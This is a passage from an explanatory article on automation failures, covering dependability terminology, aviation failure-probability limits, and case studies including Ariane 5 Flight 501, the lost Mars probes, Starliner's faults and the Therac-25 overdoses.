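# Automation failures in aviation, spaceflight and control software, and what they teach about AI

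## Terms and ideas needed to follow the accidents

Automation is machinery or software that senses, decides or acts in place of a person. Examples include the autopilot that holds an airliner at its altitude, the program that steers a rocket and the computer that controls the beam of a radiation therapy machine. Automation usually works, but its failures have taught engineers a great deal about automated control. A few failures come up in almost every discussion of the subject: the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s, the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, Air France flight 447 in 2009, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Writers on AI cite the same cases because AI also takes over sensing and deciding from people. The Apollo and Space Shuttle programs are also part of this history, as projects whose flight software worked reliably.

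An automation failure is an event in which automation causes or contributes to harm or loss through what it does or doesn't do, even if no part is broken. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard vocabulary for the field, describes how a system can fail either by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for.

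*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis by two MIT engineers, illustrates the second way with an airliner that landed on a very wet runway. Its thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forward to slow the aircraft after touchdown, are dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them until the wheels carried weight and spun fast enough. On this landing the wheels skimmed over the water, so these conditions were not met. The reversers stayed locked, as the designers had specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. A search for broken parts alone would have found nothing to repair. In lecture slides about another loss, Thomas (2024) writes that the software "worked as designed". In such cases, the people who wrote the requirement may be to blame rather than the software.

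### The control loop

Most of the automation in these accidents is what engineers call a control loop. Leveson and Thomas work through an example in detail, an airliner's autobrake. The pilots arm it before landing. At touchdown, sensors measure how fast the wheels are turning and whether they carry weight. If the readings indicate that the aircraft is on the ground and still rolling, a computer sends a brake command. Actuators, in this case hydraulic valves, press the brakes. The wheels slow, the sensor readings change, and the cycle repeats until the aircraft reaches taxi speed. The pilots are the operators, who watch for warnings and can switch the autobrake off.

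The computer gets information about the runway only from those readings. It stores a record of the aircraft's state (in flight, rolling, stopped) and uses that record to choose its commands. Leveson and Thomas call this the process model, and many of their accident scenarios result from a process model that no longer matches the aircraft's actual state.

Problems can arise at any point in the loop. A wheel-speed sensor may stop working, or it may work correctly and still mislead. For example, a locked wheel on a slippery runway gives a correct reading of zero while the aircraft is still sliding. A crosswind landing can produce conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground. The computer may lose power or process data too slowly. Its program may assume without checking that an earlier brake command worked, or it may treat a momentary wheel speed of zero as proof that the aircraft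 has stopped, and so withhold the brakes. An actuator, such as a valve, may respond slowly, or a wiring mistake may keep the command from reaching it. A valve can also apply the brakes during takeoff without any command, even when the computer is working correctly.

The operators are also part of the control loop, and they can make mistakes too. A crew may see a fault warning and leave the unit on because no procedure told them to switch it off. They may also switch it off when it is working normally and lose the anti-skid function it provides. Pilots have a mental process model, which can be as wrong as the computer's. Thomas (2020) analyses a crash into a sea wall in which the pilot raised the nose at low airspeed, believing that engine thrust was rising or would rise to match. Such a belief is hard to correct in flight. ICAO's *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a training aid that Airbus, Boeing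 and other manufacturers drew up with the UN's aviation agency, acknowledges that the systems behind an autopilot are so interconnected that a pilot may struggle to find the cause of an anomaly.

### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues use "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday English, for successive stages from a cause to its consequence. A fault is the cause, such as a cracked wire, a missing check in a program or a bad assumption in a requirement. An error is a wrong state inside the system, such as a stored value that does not match the world, and it may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system stops delivering correct service.

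The earlier example of a momentary zero in wheel speed shows how a fault, an error and a failure differ. The fault is in the program, which lacks a check to distinguish a locked wheel from a stationary aircraft. It stays dormant as long as the wheels never lock. When a wheel stops for an instant on a slippery runway, the fault becomes active and causes an error, in which the computer's memory records a moving aircraft as stopped. If the reading recovers before the program next uses it, the error has no effect, and many errors end this way. If the computer withholds the brakes, the autobrake has failed.

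For the aircraft, however, the failed autobrake is only a fault in one part, and pilots can keep it from spoiling the landing by braking with their feet. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes this sequence as a chain in which activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns the error into a failure, and causation makes that failure a fault for the next system.

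Aviation regulators use "error" differently from computer scientists. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, uses "error" both for a wrong act or omission by a pilot or mechanic and for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which a computer scientist would call a fault. The guidance adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. Saying "mistake" for what a person gets wrong and keeping "error" for the wrong state inside the machine is enough to separate the two usages.

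Redundancy means having more than one independent way to do the same job. If one sensor or computer fails, another can take over. With three or more, the system can also compare them and reject the one that disagrees, which is called voting. Redundancy protects a system only to the extent that the copies are independent. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several copies at once, and adding more copies does not prevent this.

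### Severity and probability

Regulators grade a malfunction by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and they call that effect a failure condition. The same broken part can produce different failure conditions. An autobrake that gives no command matters little on a long dry runway but more on a short wet one, which is why the FAA's definition takes into account the phase of flight and the weather.

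Each grade has a limit on the average probability of the failure condition per flight hour. A limit of 10⁻⁵ means once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous flying. A limit of 10⁻⁷ means once in ten million hours, and 10⁻⁹ means once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The last column gives the number of times a failure condition exactly at its limit would occur over the life of a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airplanes of one type, each flying 60,000 hours.

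| Rating | What it means | Limit per flight hour | Occurrences in the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins, a little more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | 60,000 |
| Major | Significantly thinner margins or a crew with markedly more to do; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 600 |
| Hazardous | Much thinner margins, or a crew so overloaded that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
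| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 |

So the designers of this fleet may expect a hazardous failure condition to occur a few times, but they must show that a catastrophic one will probably never occur (0.06 is about one chance in seventeen).

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each failure condition separately. According to the FAA's history, the figure comes from the British rules for Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system-related disasters together. Adding up every hazard on an airplane was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹. If an airplane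 had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet in the example would lose about six aircraft. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it considers the safety record since then acceptable. It also says that the values are not targets for the accident rate.

The limits on failure probability are not enough on their own. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so a designer cannot rely on one extremely reliable component. The limits also work best for parts that break at random. A mistake in a requirement has no comparable hourly rate, because it is present on every flight and takes effect when a situation exposes it. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of checking requirements and design. The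 process is more rigorous for higher severity ratings, so a rating that is too low means both a looser limit and less scrutiny.

Analysts also leave crew mistakes out of the probability calculations, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on them. They ask instead whether the crew would recognise the problem and could respond in time without excessive workload. If so, analysts may assume the crew will respond.

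Even for hardware, a calculated failure rate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Leveson and Thomas cite a maker of aircraft lithium-ion batteries whose analysis predicted that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

### Angle of attack, stall and trim

A wing's lift depends largely on its speed and its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical angle, which on many wings is around 15 to 20 degrees at low speed. Beyond that, air no longer flows smoothly over the upper surface, lift falls and the wing stalls. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness*, a fact sheet for private pilots, stresses that stalls are caused by the angle of attack, not low speed, so a wing can stall at any airspeed, in any attitude and at any power setting. Pilots recover by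 reducing the angle, normally by lowering the nose. Pitch is a different quantity, the tilt of the nose above or below the horizon. An aircraft climbing along a path 3 degrees above the horizontal with its nose 5 degrees up has an angle of attack of about 2 degrees. One sinking along a path 10 degrees below the horizontal with its nose 15 degrees up has an angle of attack of about 25 degrees and has stalled, even though its nose is above the horizon. Pilots control pitch with the elevators, hinged panels on the back of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. So that pilots don't have to hold the controls against a constant force, most jets can also tilt the whole stabilizer until the aircraft keeps the desired pitch by itself. This is called stabilizer trim, and it uses hydraulic or electric jackscrews like those described in AVweb's *Pelican’s Perch #27*. The stabilizer is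 much larger than the elevators, so if it tilts far enough the wrong way, the pilots may not have enough elevator to hold the nose where they want it.

### The main accidents

The last column names the task that each accident best illustrates. In most of them other tasks went wrong as well.

| Date | System | Deaths or loss | Task that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, US and Canada | Six massive overdoses, at least three deaths | Keeping a safeguard outside the software |
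| 20 January 1992 | Airbus A320, Air Inter 148, near Strasbourg | 87 deaths | Showing what the automation is doing |
| 4 June 1996 | Ariane 5 rocket, first flight | Rocket and four satellites | Stating the conditions the software was built for |
| 23 September 1999 | Mars Climate Orbiter | Spacecraft | Stating the conditions the software was built for |
| 3 December 1999 | Mars Polar Lander | Spacecraft | Stating the conditions the software was built for |
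| 1 July 2002 | Tupolev Tu-154 and Boeing 757, collision over Überlingen, Germany | 71 deaths | Dividing authority between pilots and automation |
| 14 August 2003 | Alarm software in an Ohio power-grid control room | Blackout for about 50 million people | Making alarms report their own failure |
| September 2007 | Toyota Camry, Oklahoma | One death; the part played by software is in dispute | Showing that software is reliable enough |
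| 7 October 2008 | Airbus A330, Qantas 72, off Western Australia | No deaths, more than 100 injuries | Guarding against false sensor data |
| 1 June 2009 | Airbus A330, Air France 447, over the Atlantic | 228 deaths | Returning control to the pilots |
| 6 July 2013 | Boeing 777, Asiana 214, San Francisco | 3 deaths | Showing what the automation is doing |
| 29 October 2018 | Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air 610, off Indonesia | 189 deaths | Rating the hazard of a malfunction |
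| 10 March 2019 | Boeing 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 157 deaths | Rating the hazard of a malfunction; overseeing the manufacturer |

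## Stating the conditions software was built for: Ariane 5 and lost spacecraft

Software doesn't wear out, so a program that has flown many times without trouble is an obvious candidate for the next vehicle. But its record is evidence only about the speeds, units, timings and sequences of events it met in service and in testing. A system's validated operating conditions are the inputs and situations for which someone has shown that it works.

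The builder of a new rocket can reuse an existing navigation unit unchanged, adapt one, or commission a new one. Reusing a unit unchanged is cheap and avoids the risk that an engineer breaks working code while editing it. It also carries over every assumption the original programmers made, including those nobody wrote down. An adapted unit can drop functions the new rocket doesn't need, but the team then has to test it again. A new unit can follow the new requirements from the start, though it has no service record. Reuse is often sensible, but it goes wrong when the builder treats the unit's old record as evidence of how it will perform in new conditions.

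Projects tend to lose track of software's assumptions at a few points. When a team reuses software on another vehicle, it may never read the document that states the software's limits. When two teams connect their programs, they may unknowingly assume different units or clock start times. A late change, such as a new landing site or a retyped constant, can also take a system outside the conditions that reviewers approved.

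Engineers have several ways to catch this. They can write down each component's limits, including the ranges, units and timing it depends on. They can check an interface by sending a known physical quantity through the software on both sides and comparing the result with the true value. They can also run a closed-loop test, in which the real unit's output moves a simulated vehicle and the vehicle's motion feeds back into the unit's inputs. Recording limits costs little, while a closed-loop test with real hardware can be expensive. But recorded limits help only if somebody compares them with the new conditions, and a test covers only the situations that the testers include.

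### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The first Ariane 5 lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million dollars, plus a year's delay. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, reconstructed the accident from telemetry and from the memory of two navigation units recovered from the mangrove swamp and savanna near the pad (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

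These units, called inertial reference systems, measure rotation with gyroscopes and acceleration with accelerometers. Each has a computer that works out the rocket's attitude and velocity and sends them to the main computer, which swivels the engine nozzles to steer. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running on standby. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

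Before launch, an inertial unit finds which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation while the rocket stands still. This alignment takes 45 minutes or more. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode 9 seconds before ignition, and the engineers let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after that. If the countdown stopped at the last moment, the ground crew could then restart it without a fresh alignment and still use a short launch window. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality. The inquiry board presumed this was because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. So on Ariane 5 the function ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless because it treated the rocket's real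 motion as sensor offsets.

Among the values it computes is the horizontal bias, an indicator of alignment precision that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program held this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the bias grew past the limit. The rest took less than three seconds:

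1. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the conversion failed in the standby unit, and its processor shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed in the same way.
3. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer used it as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the nozzles to their extreme position, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
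5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and at 39 seconds the aerodynamic loads began to tear the boosters from the core. This triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after it failed.

The shutdown in step 1 followed the specification. On any exception (the signal a program raises when it cannot carry out an instruction normally), the unit had to report the failure, store the circumstances in memory and stop its processor. Stopping makes sense if a chip has broken at random, because a healthy standby can take over. Lions and his colleagues traced the rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. Here both units contained the same design mistake, so both shut down (a common-mode failure). An inertial unit cannot restart in flight because its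 attitude is too hard to recalculate.

The board wanted units to keep sending their best estimate after a fault like this. That was plainly right for Flight 501, since the failed calculation served no purpose and the rest of the unit was working. It is more debatable as a general rule, because a unit that carries on after a fault may send plausible but wrong numbers. If an independent backup is available, a clean shutdown may be safer. To choose, a designer has to know whether the backup would fail for the same reason.

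### The unguarded variable and the test not run

The engineers had analysed which operations could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of an overflow. They protected only four, because each check on a conversion takes some of the unit's computing capacity and they wanted to use no more than 80 percent of it. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that physics limited the value or that the margin was large.

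The conclusion was correct for the bias on Ariane 4, because on that rocket's trajectory the value could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also found that the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The source code contained no direct explanation for leaving the three variables unprotected, and an outside reviewer would have had to find the assumption in a very large body of documents.

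The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its environment, even beyond what the project expected for Ariane 5, but never ran it through the new rocket's countdown and flight because the specification did not include them. The testers could have done this on the ground by mounting the unit on a turntable to imitate rotation and injecting simulated accelerometer signals. The board judged that such a test would have exposed the fault.

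There was another opportunity at the simulation facility where engineers flew the complete rocket in closed loop, with normal trajectories, degraded ones and equipment failures. Much of the equipment there was real, but software models stood in for both inertial units. The original plan had been to include the real units. In 1992 the project dropped this, for reasons that the board accepted as technically valid:

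- The units would already have passed their own qualification.
- The electronics that generated the test signals were not precise enough to check navigation accuracy.
- Engineers can simulate failure modes only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6.

The Lions report argues that a system test should also show that the parts work together in the new application, and that some loss of accuracy was acceptable because analysis and computer simulation could demonstrate navigation precision separately. After the accident, investigators ran the inertial reference unit's software with trajectory data from the flight, and it failed the same way.

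ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release issued jointly with the French space agency CNES, announced the fixes. The programme would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down after a fault, run real trajectories through the unit's electronics and use real equipment in system tests wherever possible. Equipment makers and system designers would also exchange information, so that the makers knew how the rocket would use their product.

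### Software error or system error

The board blamed "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, accepted the board's account of events but rejected this diagnosis. He argued that the programmers wrote a conversion procedure that was correct for the specification they had. The range of the horizontal bias is a matter of physics, since it follows from the rocket's velocity, and programmers cannot be expected to guess it. He added that if the engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit store, Flight 501 would have failed in the same way, and the board would have had to call it a hardware error.

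Le Lann lists ten faults in how the project captured its requirements, designed the computing system and chose its dimensions. Nobody specified that alignment should stop at lift-off or how an inertial unit might fail. The design implicitly assumed that at most one unit would fail and that it would then go silent, but the failed units transmitted error messages. The main computer had no separate task for handling such messages and no way to mask wrong values. Le Lann proposes "proof-based" system engineering, in which designers state every assumption and prove, before anyone builds a part, that correct parts will make a correct system.

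Much of the disagreement between Le Lann and the board is about labels. The board also faulted the missing trajectory data, the reviews and the system tests, and it recommended adding trajectory data to specifications. Le Lann is unfair when he says that the board ignored the weakness of identical redundancy, since its report warns that losing a software function is hazardous because the same software runs in both units. Still, the label affects where people look next. Engineers who are told that the cause was a "software error" will re-read their code, and that would not have revealed a velocity that the specification left out. On this point Le Lann's argument is stronger than the board's. His case for proofs is weaker. A proof takes its assumptions as given, so it would have helped only if his method had made somebody ask for the Ariane 5 velocity range. He believes that it would have,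 but in 1996 he could cite only a few applications, in avionics, aircraft landing systems and nuclear plant safety.

### Would a contract in the code have caught it?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, offered a more specific remedy. A contract states, in the program itself, what a routine requires from its caller (a precondition) and what it guarantees in return (a postcondition). Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, can check contracts automatically. Jézéquel and Meyer defend the original engineers, because the analysis was right for Ariane 4 and a programmer who has proved that something cannot happen is entitled not to check for it. In their view the mistake was to reuse a module that had no precise specification attached. They propose a precondition requiring that the bias not exceed a stated maximum. They argue that reviewers would then have checked every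 call against it, and the crash would "probably" not have happened.

Garlington (1997) points out in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that the proposed precondition has mistakes. It applies to a routine that turns one integer into another, but the step that failed was the conversion from floating point, so the unit would have failed before reaching the check. It sets no lower bound, so a large negative value would pass and cause the same failure. And if the routine rescales the number before storing it, the right maximum is not 32,767.

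Garlington's other objections would hold even for a perfectly worded contract. The partners had excluded the trajectory from the specification, so a reviewer at the unit's supplier would have had nothing to compare the contract's maximum with. Tests without the trajectory would not have violated the precondition either. Checks that stay on during flight use computing capacity, and Jézéquel and Meyer concede that the project would probably have switched them off. Garlington argues that an integrated test would have exposed the fault without any reviews or changes to the code.

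Peter Ladkin, in a commentary published at the University of Bielefeld (1998), agrees with Garlington that the failure was a requirements error. He says the natural remedy is a better requirements process, including integrated testing. But he accepts part of the other side's conclusion. He considers it good practice to document the assumed range of a variable, and says that a language requiring programmers to write an explicit "no handler" would draw safety examiners' attention to each unguarded conversion, unless they skimmed past it. Meyer later wrote, in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel* (2000), that the article did not claim that Eiffel alone would have avoided the bug, and Jézéquel also described its aims as much more modest than Garlington supposed.

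Despite the dispute, the contract is still useful because it puts the limit where the next user will see it. But it doesn't supply the value the software will meet in flight, and the Ariane 5 specification left that value out. The integrated test could expose the problem even if nobody noticed the limit, as long as someone fed in the right trajectory.

### Wrong units, wrong constants and unexpected surroundings

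Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because of a unit mismatch between two organisations. Its builder, Lockheed Martin, supplied a ground program that calculated the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds. The navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) read the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit that the interface specification required. One pound-force second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so they accounted for less than a quarter of each push. Each error was tiny, but the thrusters fired far more often than the navigators had expected. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter passed Mars at about 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226, well below the 80 or so that it could survive. The navigators had noticed inconsistencies in their data, but nobody reported them through the formal anomaly process. Running one thruster firing of known size through both programs would have revealed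 the mismatch.

A wrong constant ruined the launch of a Milstar military communications satellite on 30 April 1999. Someone preparing the data for the Centaur upper stage of a Titan rocket entered a filter constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The filter reduced the measured roll rate to almost zero, the stage lost control, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit. The program was sound, but the independent testers had run it with default constants instead of the ones used in flight.

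Mars Polar Lander was lost on 3 December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause is uncertain. According to JPL's review board, the most likely explanation is that the jolt of the legs unfolding, about 1,500 metres up, made sensors in them produce a brief false signal of touchdown, which the software stored. When the software began to use the touchdown sensors at a height of 40 metres, it would have shut down the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4. Engineers knew that the sensors could give such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. A wiring mistake had hidden the problem in a test of the leg deployment, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

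The landers Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R Mission 1 encountered conditions that their designers had not simulated well enough. On 19 October 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli swung under its parachute above Mars more violently than its designers had predicted, and its rotation sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The software added up those readings and calculated that the lander was tilted about 165 degrees from the vertical, almost upside down. To get the height, it multiplied the radar distance by the cosine of that angle, about −0.97. The lander was 3.7 kilometres above the surface, but the software calculated that it was about 3.6 kilometres below it. The software did not check whether a height was possible. The lander released its parachute, fired its engines for about three seconds and fell.

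When Hakuto-R, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crossed the rim of a lunar crater in April 2023, its measured height jumped by about 3 kilometres because the ground dropped away. The software rejected the correct radar reading as a sensor fault and relied on its own estimate, whereas Schiaparelli's software had accepted an impossible value. Hakuto-R slowed to a hover about 5 kilometres up, ran out of propellant and crashed. The company had changed the landing site after the critical design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach. A plausibility check depends on its designers knowing what the vehicle will fly over.

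### Starliner's timer and its thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule, which NASA commissioned to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, has had software and hardware faults on different flights. Software caused the failure of its first uncrewed test in December 2019. The capsule read the mission time from the Atlas rocket at the wrong point in the countdown, so its clock was about eleven hours off. After separation, the capsule followed the steps for a different part of the mission, burned too much propellant and did not reach the station. Boeing and its launch partner had ended their joint test before the clock error would have appeared. According to NASA, the independent review that followed covered two coding errors and an unexpected loss of communication with the ground.

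The crewed flight of June 2024 had a different problem. Five of the 28 small thrusters on the service module stopped working during the approach to the station, and the capsule temporarily could not fully control its movement. The crew and ground controllers got four of the five working again and docked. NASA brought the capsule home without its crew that September, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025.

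SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) gives the investigators' most probable causes. Teflon seals in the oxidizer valves had bulged and restricted the flow, and some of the oxidizer had vaporized. Helium also leaked through seals that did not withstand the oxidizer. A crew module thruster failed during descent, and corrosion is the leading theory. Fault-detection software switched off the five thrusters, and the guidance software's many firing requests added to the mechanical load on the valves. Neither was a coding error like the one in 2019. Investigators found that manual piloting did not specifically contribute.

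The hardware had nevertheless left its validated operating conditions, and people knew that it might. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes tests before the 2019 flight which showed that heat around the thrusters could exceed their qualification limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the investigators' report. The root causes they named were organisational: NASA's hands-off contract, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a programme culture that wanted two successful providers. In February 2026 NASA classified the crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial damage. It said that technical work on the root causes was continuing.

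When NASA and Boeing presented their repair plan on 28 September 2026, officials attributed the helium leaks to seals that had degraded in contact with the oxidizer, and the crew module's thruster failure to corrosion from leftover fuel and carbon dioxide in the air, as *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (2026) reports. Boeing has changed the seal material and will flush out the leftover fuel. On the service module, it has added heat shielding and parts that carry heat away, according to Mynavi News' *ボーイングの宇宙船「スターライナー」、2028年の有人飛行再開をめざす NASAが示した改修計画とは* (2026). The next flight will carry cargo but no crew, and will measure thruster temperatures and performance in space. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives its date as January 2027.

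### What a reviewer should demand before reuse

The most useful document compares, line by line, the conditions in which the software has worked with those in which it will run. For the Ariane inertial unit, this comparison fits in a small table. The board's public report gives no values for the horizontal bias, so the fourth row is a rough estimate. It assumes that the bias grew steadily from zero at lift-off to 32,767 after 30 seconds on Ariane 5, about 1,090 per second, and a fifth as fast on Ariane 4.

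| Item | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the alignment function in flight mode | Quick restart after a late hold | None |
| Time it runs after lift-off | About 40 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| Relative build-up of horizontal velocity | 1 | 5 |
| Horizontal bias after 40 seconds (sketch) | About 8,700 | About 43,700 |
| Largest value the integer can hold | 32,767 | 32,767 |

By these figures, Ariane 4 used about 27 percent of the available range, so an engineer could fairly say it had a large margin. Ariane 5 would have needed a third more than the full range. The first row is enough to justify switching the function off, and the fourth would have been grounds to stop the launch even if nobody had noticed the first.

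A reviewer can ask for the following, and should treat a missing answer as a reason to withhold approval:

1. A list of every quantity that enters the software or passes between its parts, with its unit, range and timing. The people responsible for the new vehicle's trajectory should supply the ranges, since the supplier of the component may never have seen them.
2. A reason for every function that stays switched on. "It worked on the last vehicle" is not a reason.
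3. A written justification, with numbers, for every operation that could fail and has no guard. The engineers should work it out again for the new vehicle, and the code should point to it.
4. A description of what happens after each kind of exception, including what the receiving computer does with the last data it gets. If the backup runs the same software, the analysis should assume that both fail together.
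5. An interface test that starts from a known physical event, such as one thruster firing, and ends with the number that the last program in the chain uses.
6. A closed-loop test with the real unit, the constants that will actually fly and the whole sequence of events, continuing past the moment when one vehicle or phase hands over to the next. If a simulator replaces the unit, the team should show which other test covered what the simulator leaves out.
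7. A rule that reopens the review after a change of landing site, trajectory, constants or wiring, and that requires a fresh run of any test that the change or a wiring mistake made invalid.
8. Reviewers from outside the project who examine the arguments themselves. A signature showing that someone else made a check is not enough.
9. An explanation for every reading that did not fit, before the next flight. An unexplained anomaly may mean that the system is already outside its validated conditions.

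Some flight conditions cannot be fully reproduced on the ground, so the first flight is part of the testing. Le Lann described Flight 501 as a rather costly continuation of an incomplete test procedure. A reviewer can insist that such a flight carry no people and enough instruments to measure what the ground tests could not, and can check that the vehicle has the same parts as the one that will carry a crew. Starliner's next flight meets the first two requirements but not the third. Mynavi News reports that Boeing will finish redesigning the service module's thruster valves only after that flight, so the flight cannot show how the new valves behave in space.

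## Keeping a safeguard outside the software: Therac-25

The two navigation units on Ariane 5 failed together because they ran the same program. Safety checks written into a program have a similar weakness because they depend on the same code, memory and processor as the function they guard. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) replaced many of the usual physical safeguards on its Therac-25 radiation machine with software. The machine then gave six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

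An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless certain conditions are met. It can be hardware, such as a switch that cuts the power when a guard is open, or a check in software. A designer can use either or both.

Software checks add almost nothing to the cost of each machine, and they can compare many readings at once and describe the problem to the operator. But any mistake in them goes into every machine. Hardware interlocks cost money on every machine and need maintenance, and each usually guards against only one condition. They also break, and sometimes they stop the machine unnecessarily. But they can fail in only a few ways, so engineers can test for most of them. Using both costs the most, but then two separate faults have to coincide before anyone gets hurt, provided the hardware has its own sensor and can act without the computer.

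A hardware interlock suits a radiation machine because turning off the beam makes it safe, and a needless stop only delays a treatment. The choice is harder where blocking an action is itself dangerous, as with the interlock that kept the thrust reversers locked on a wet runway.

### Two beams from one machine

No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

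The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours directly with a narrow beam of accelerated electrons. Magnets swept the beam back and forth to spread it to a safe concentration. For deeper tissue, the beam struck a target that turned its energy into X-rays. The X-rays passed through a flattener, a cone-shaped filter that made the dose uniform but absorbed most of the radiation. X-ray mode therefore needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron mode did.

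A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. One position held the scanning magnets, and another held the target and flattener. A third, the field-light position, held a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and the machine was never supposed to fire the beam there. The main danger was an X-ray-strength beam without the target and flattener in its path.

The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 could run without a computer, which only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the older machines' interlocks. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code begun in 1972. The machine still had a system that removed power after a hardware malfunction, but AECL relied on the program to check that the turntable was in the right place.

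### The data-entry race at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed that the beam was ready.

Her quick correction triggered a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two tasks use shared data. (Another race condition silenced the alarms before the 2003 blackout.) The Therac-25's program ran several tasks side by side, and they communicated through shared variables. The program stored the mode and energy in two bytes. One task used one byte to position the turntable, while the data-entry routine used the other to choose the beam settings. That routine also set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.

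The sequence below follows Leveson and Turner's account. The 8 seconds are theirs, and the times in between are illustrative.

1. At 0 seconds, the operator has typed "x". The routine looks up the X-ray settings and starts on the magnets, switching on a flag to show that it is setting them.
2. At 1 second, the cursor reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task records that data entry is complete.
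3. At 2 seconds, the delay for the first magnet ends and the program clears the flag. It looks for edits only while the flag is on, so it will miss any that come later.
4. At 4 seconds, the operator moves the cursor up and changes "x" to "e". The turntable task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. At 6 seconds, the cursor is back on the command line, and the screen shows an electron treatment.
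6. At 8 seconds, the last magnet is ready. The routine finds that data entry is complete and moves on, with the X-ray settings still in place.

The program apparently had no check that would have caught the mismatch. When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". Its dose monitor showed 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient getting up from the table. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation, and about 500 rads to the whole body kills half the people exposed. He died five months later.

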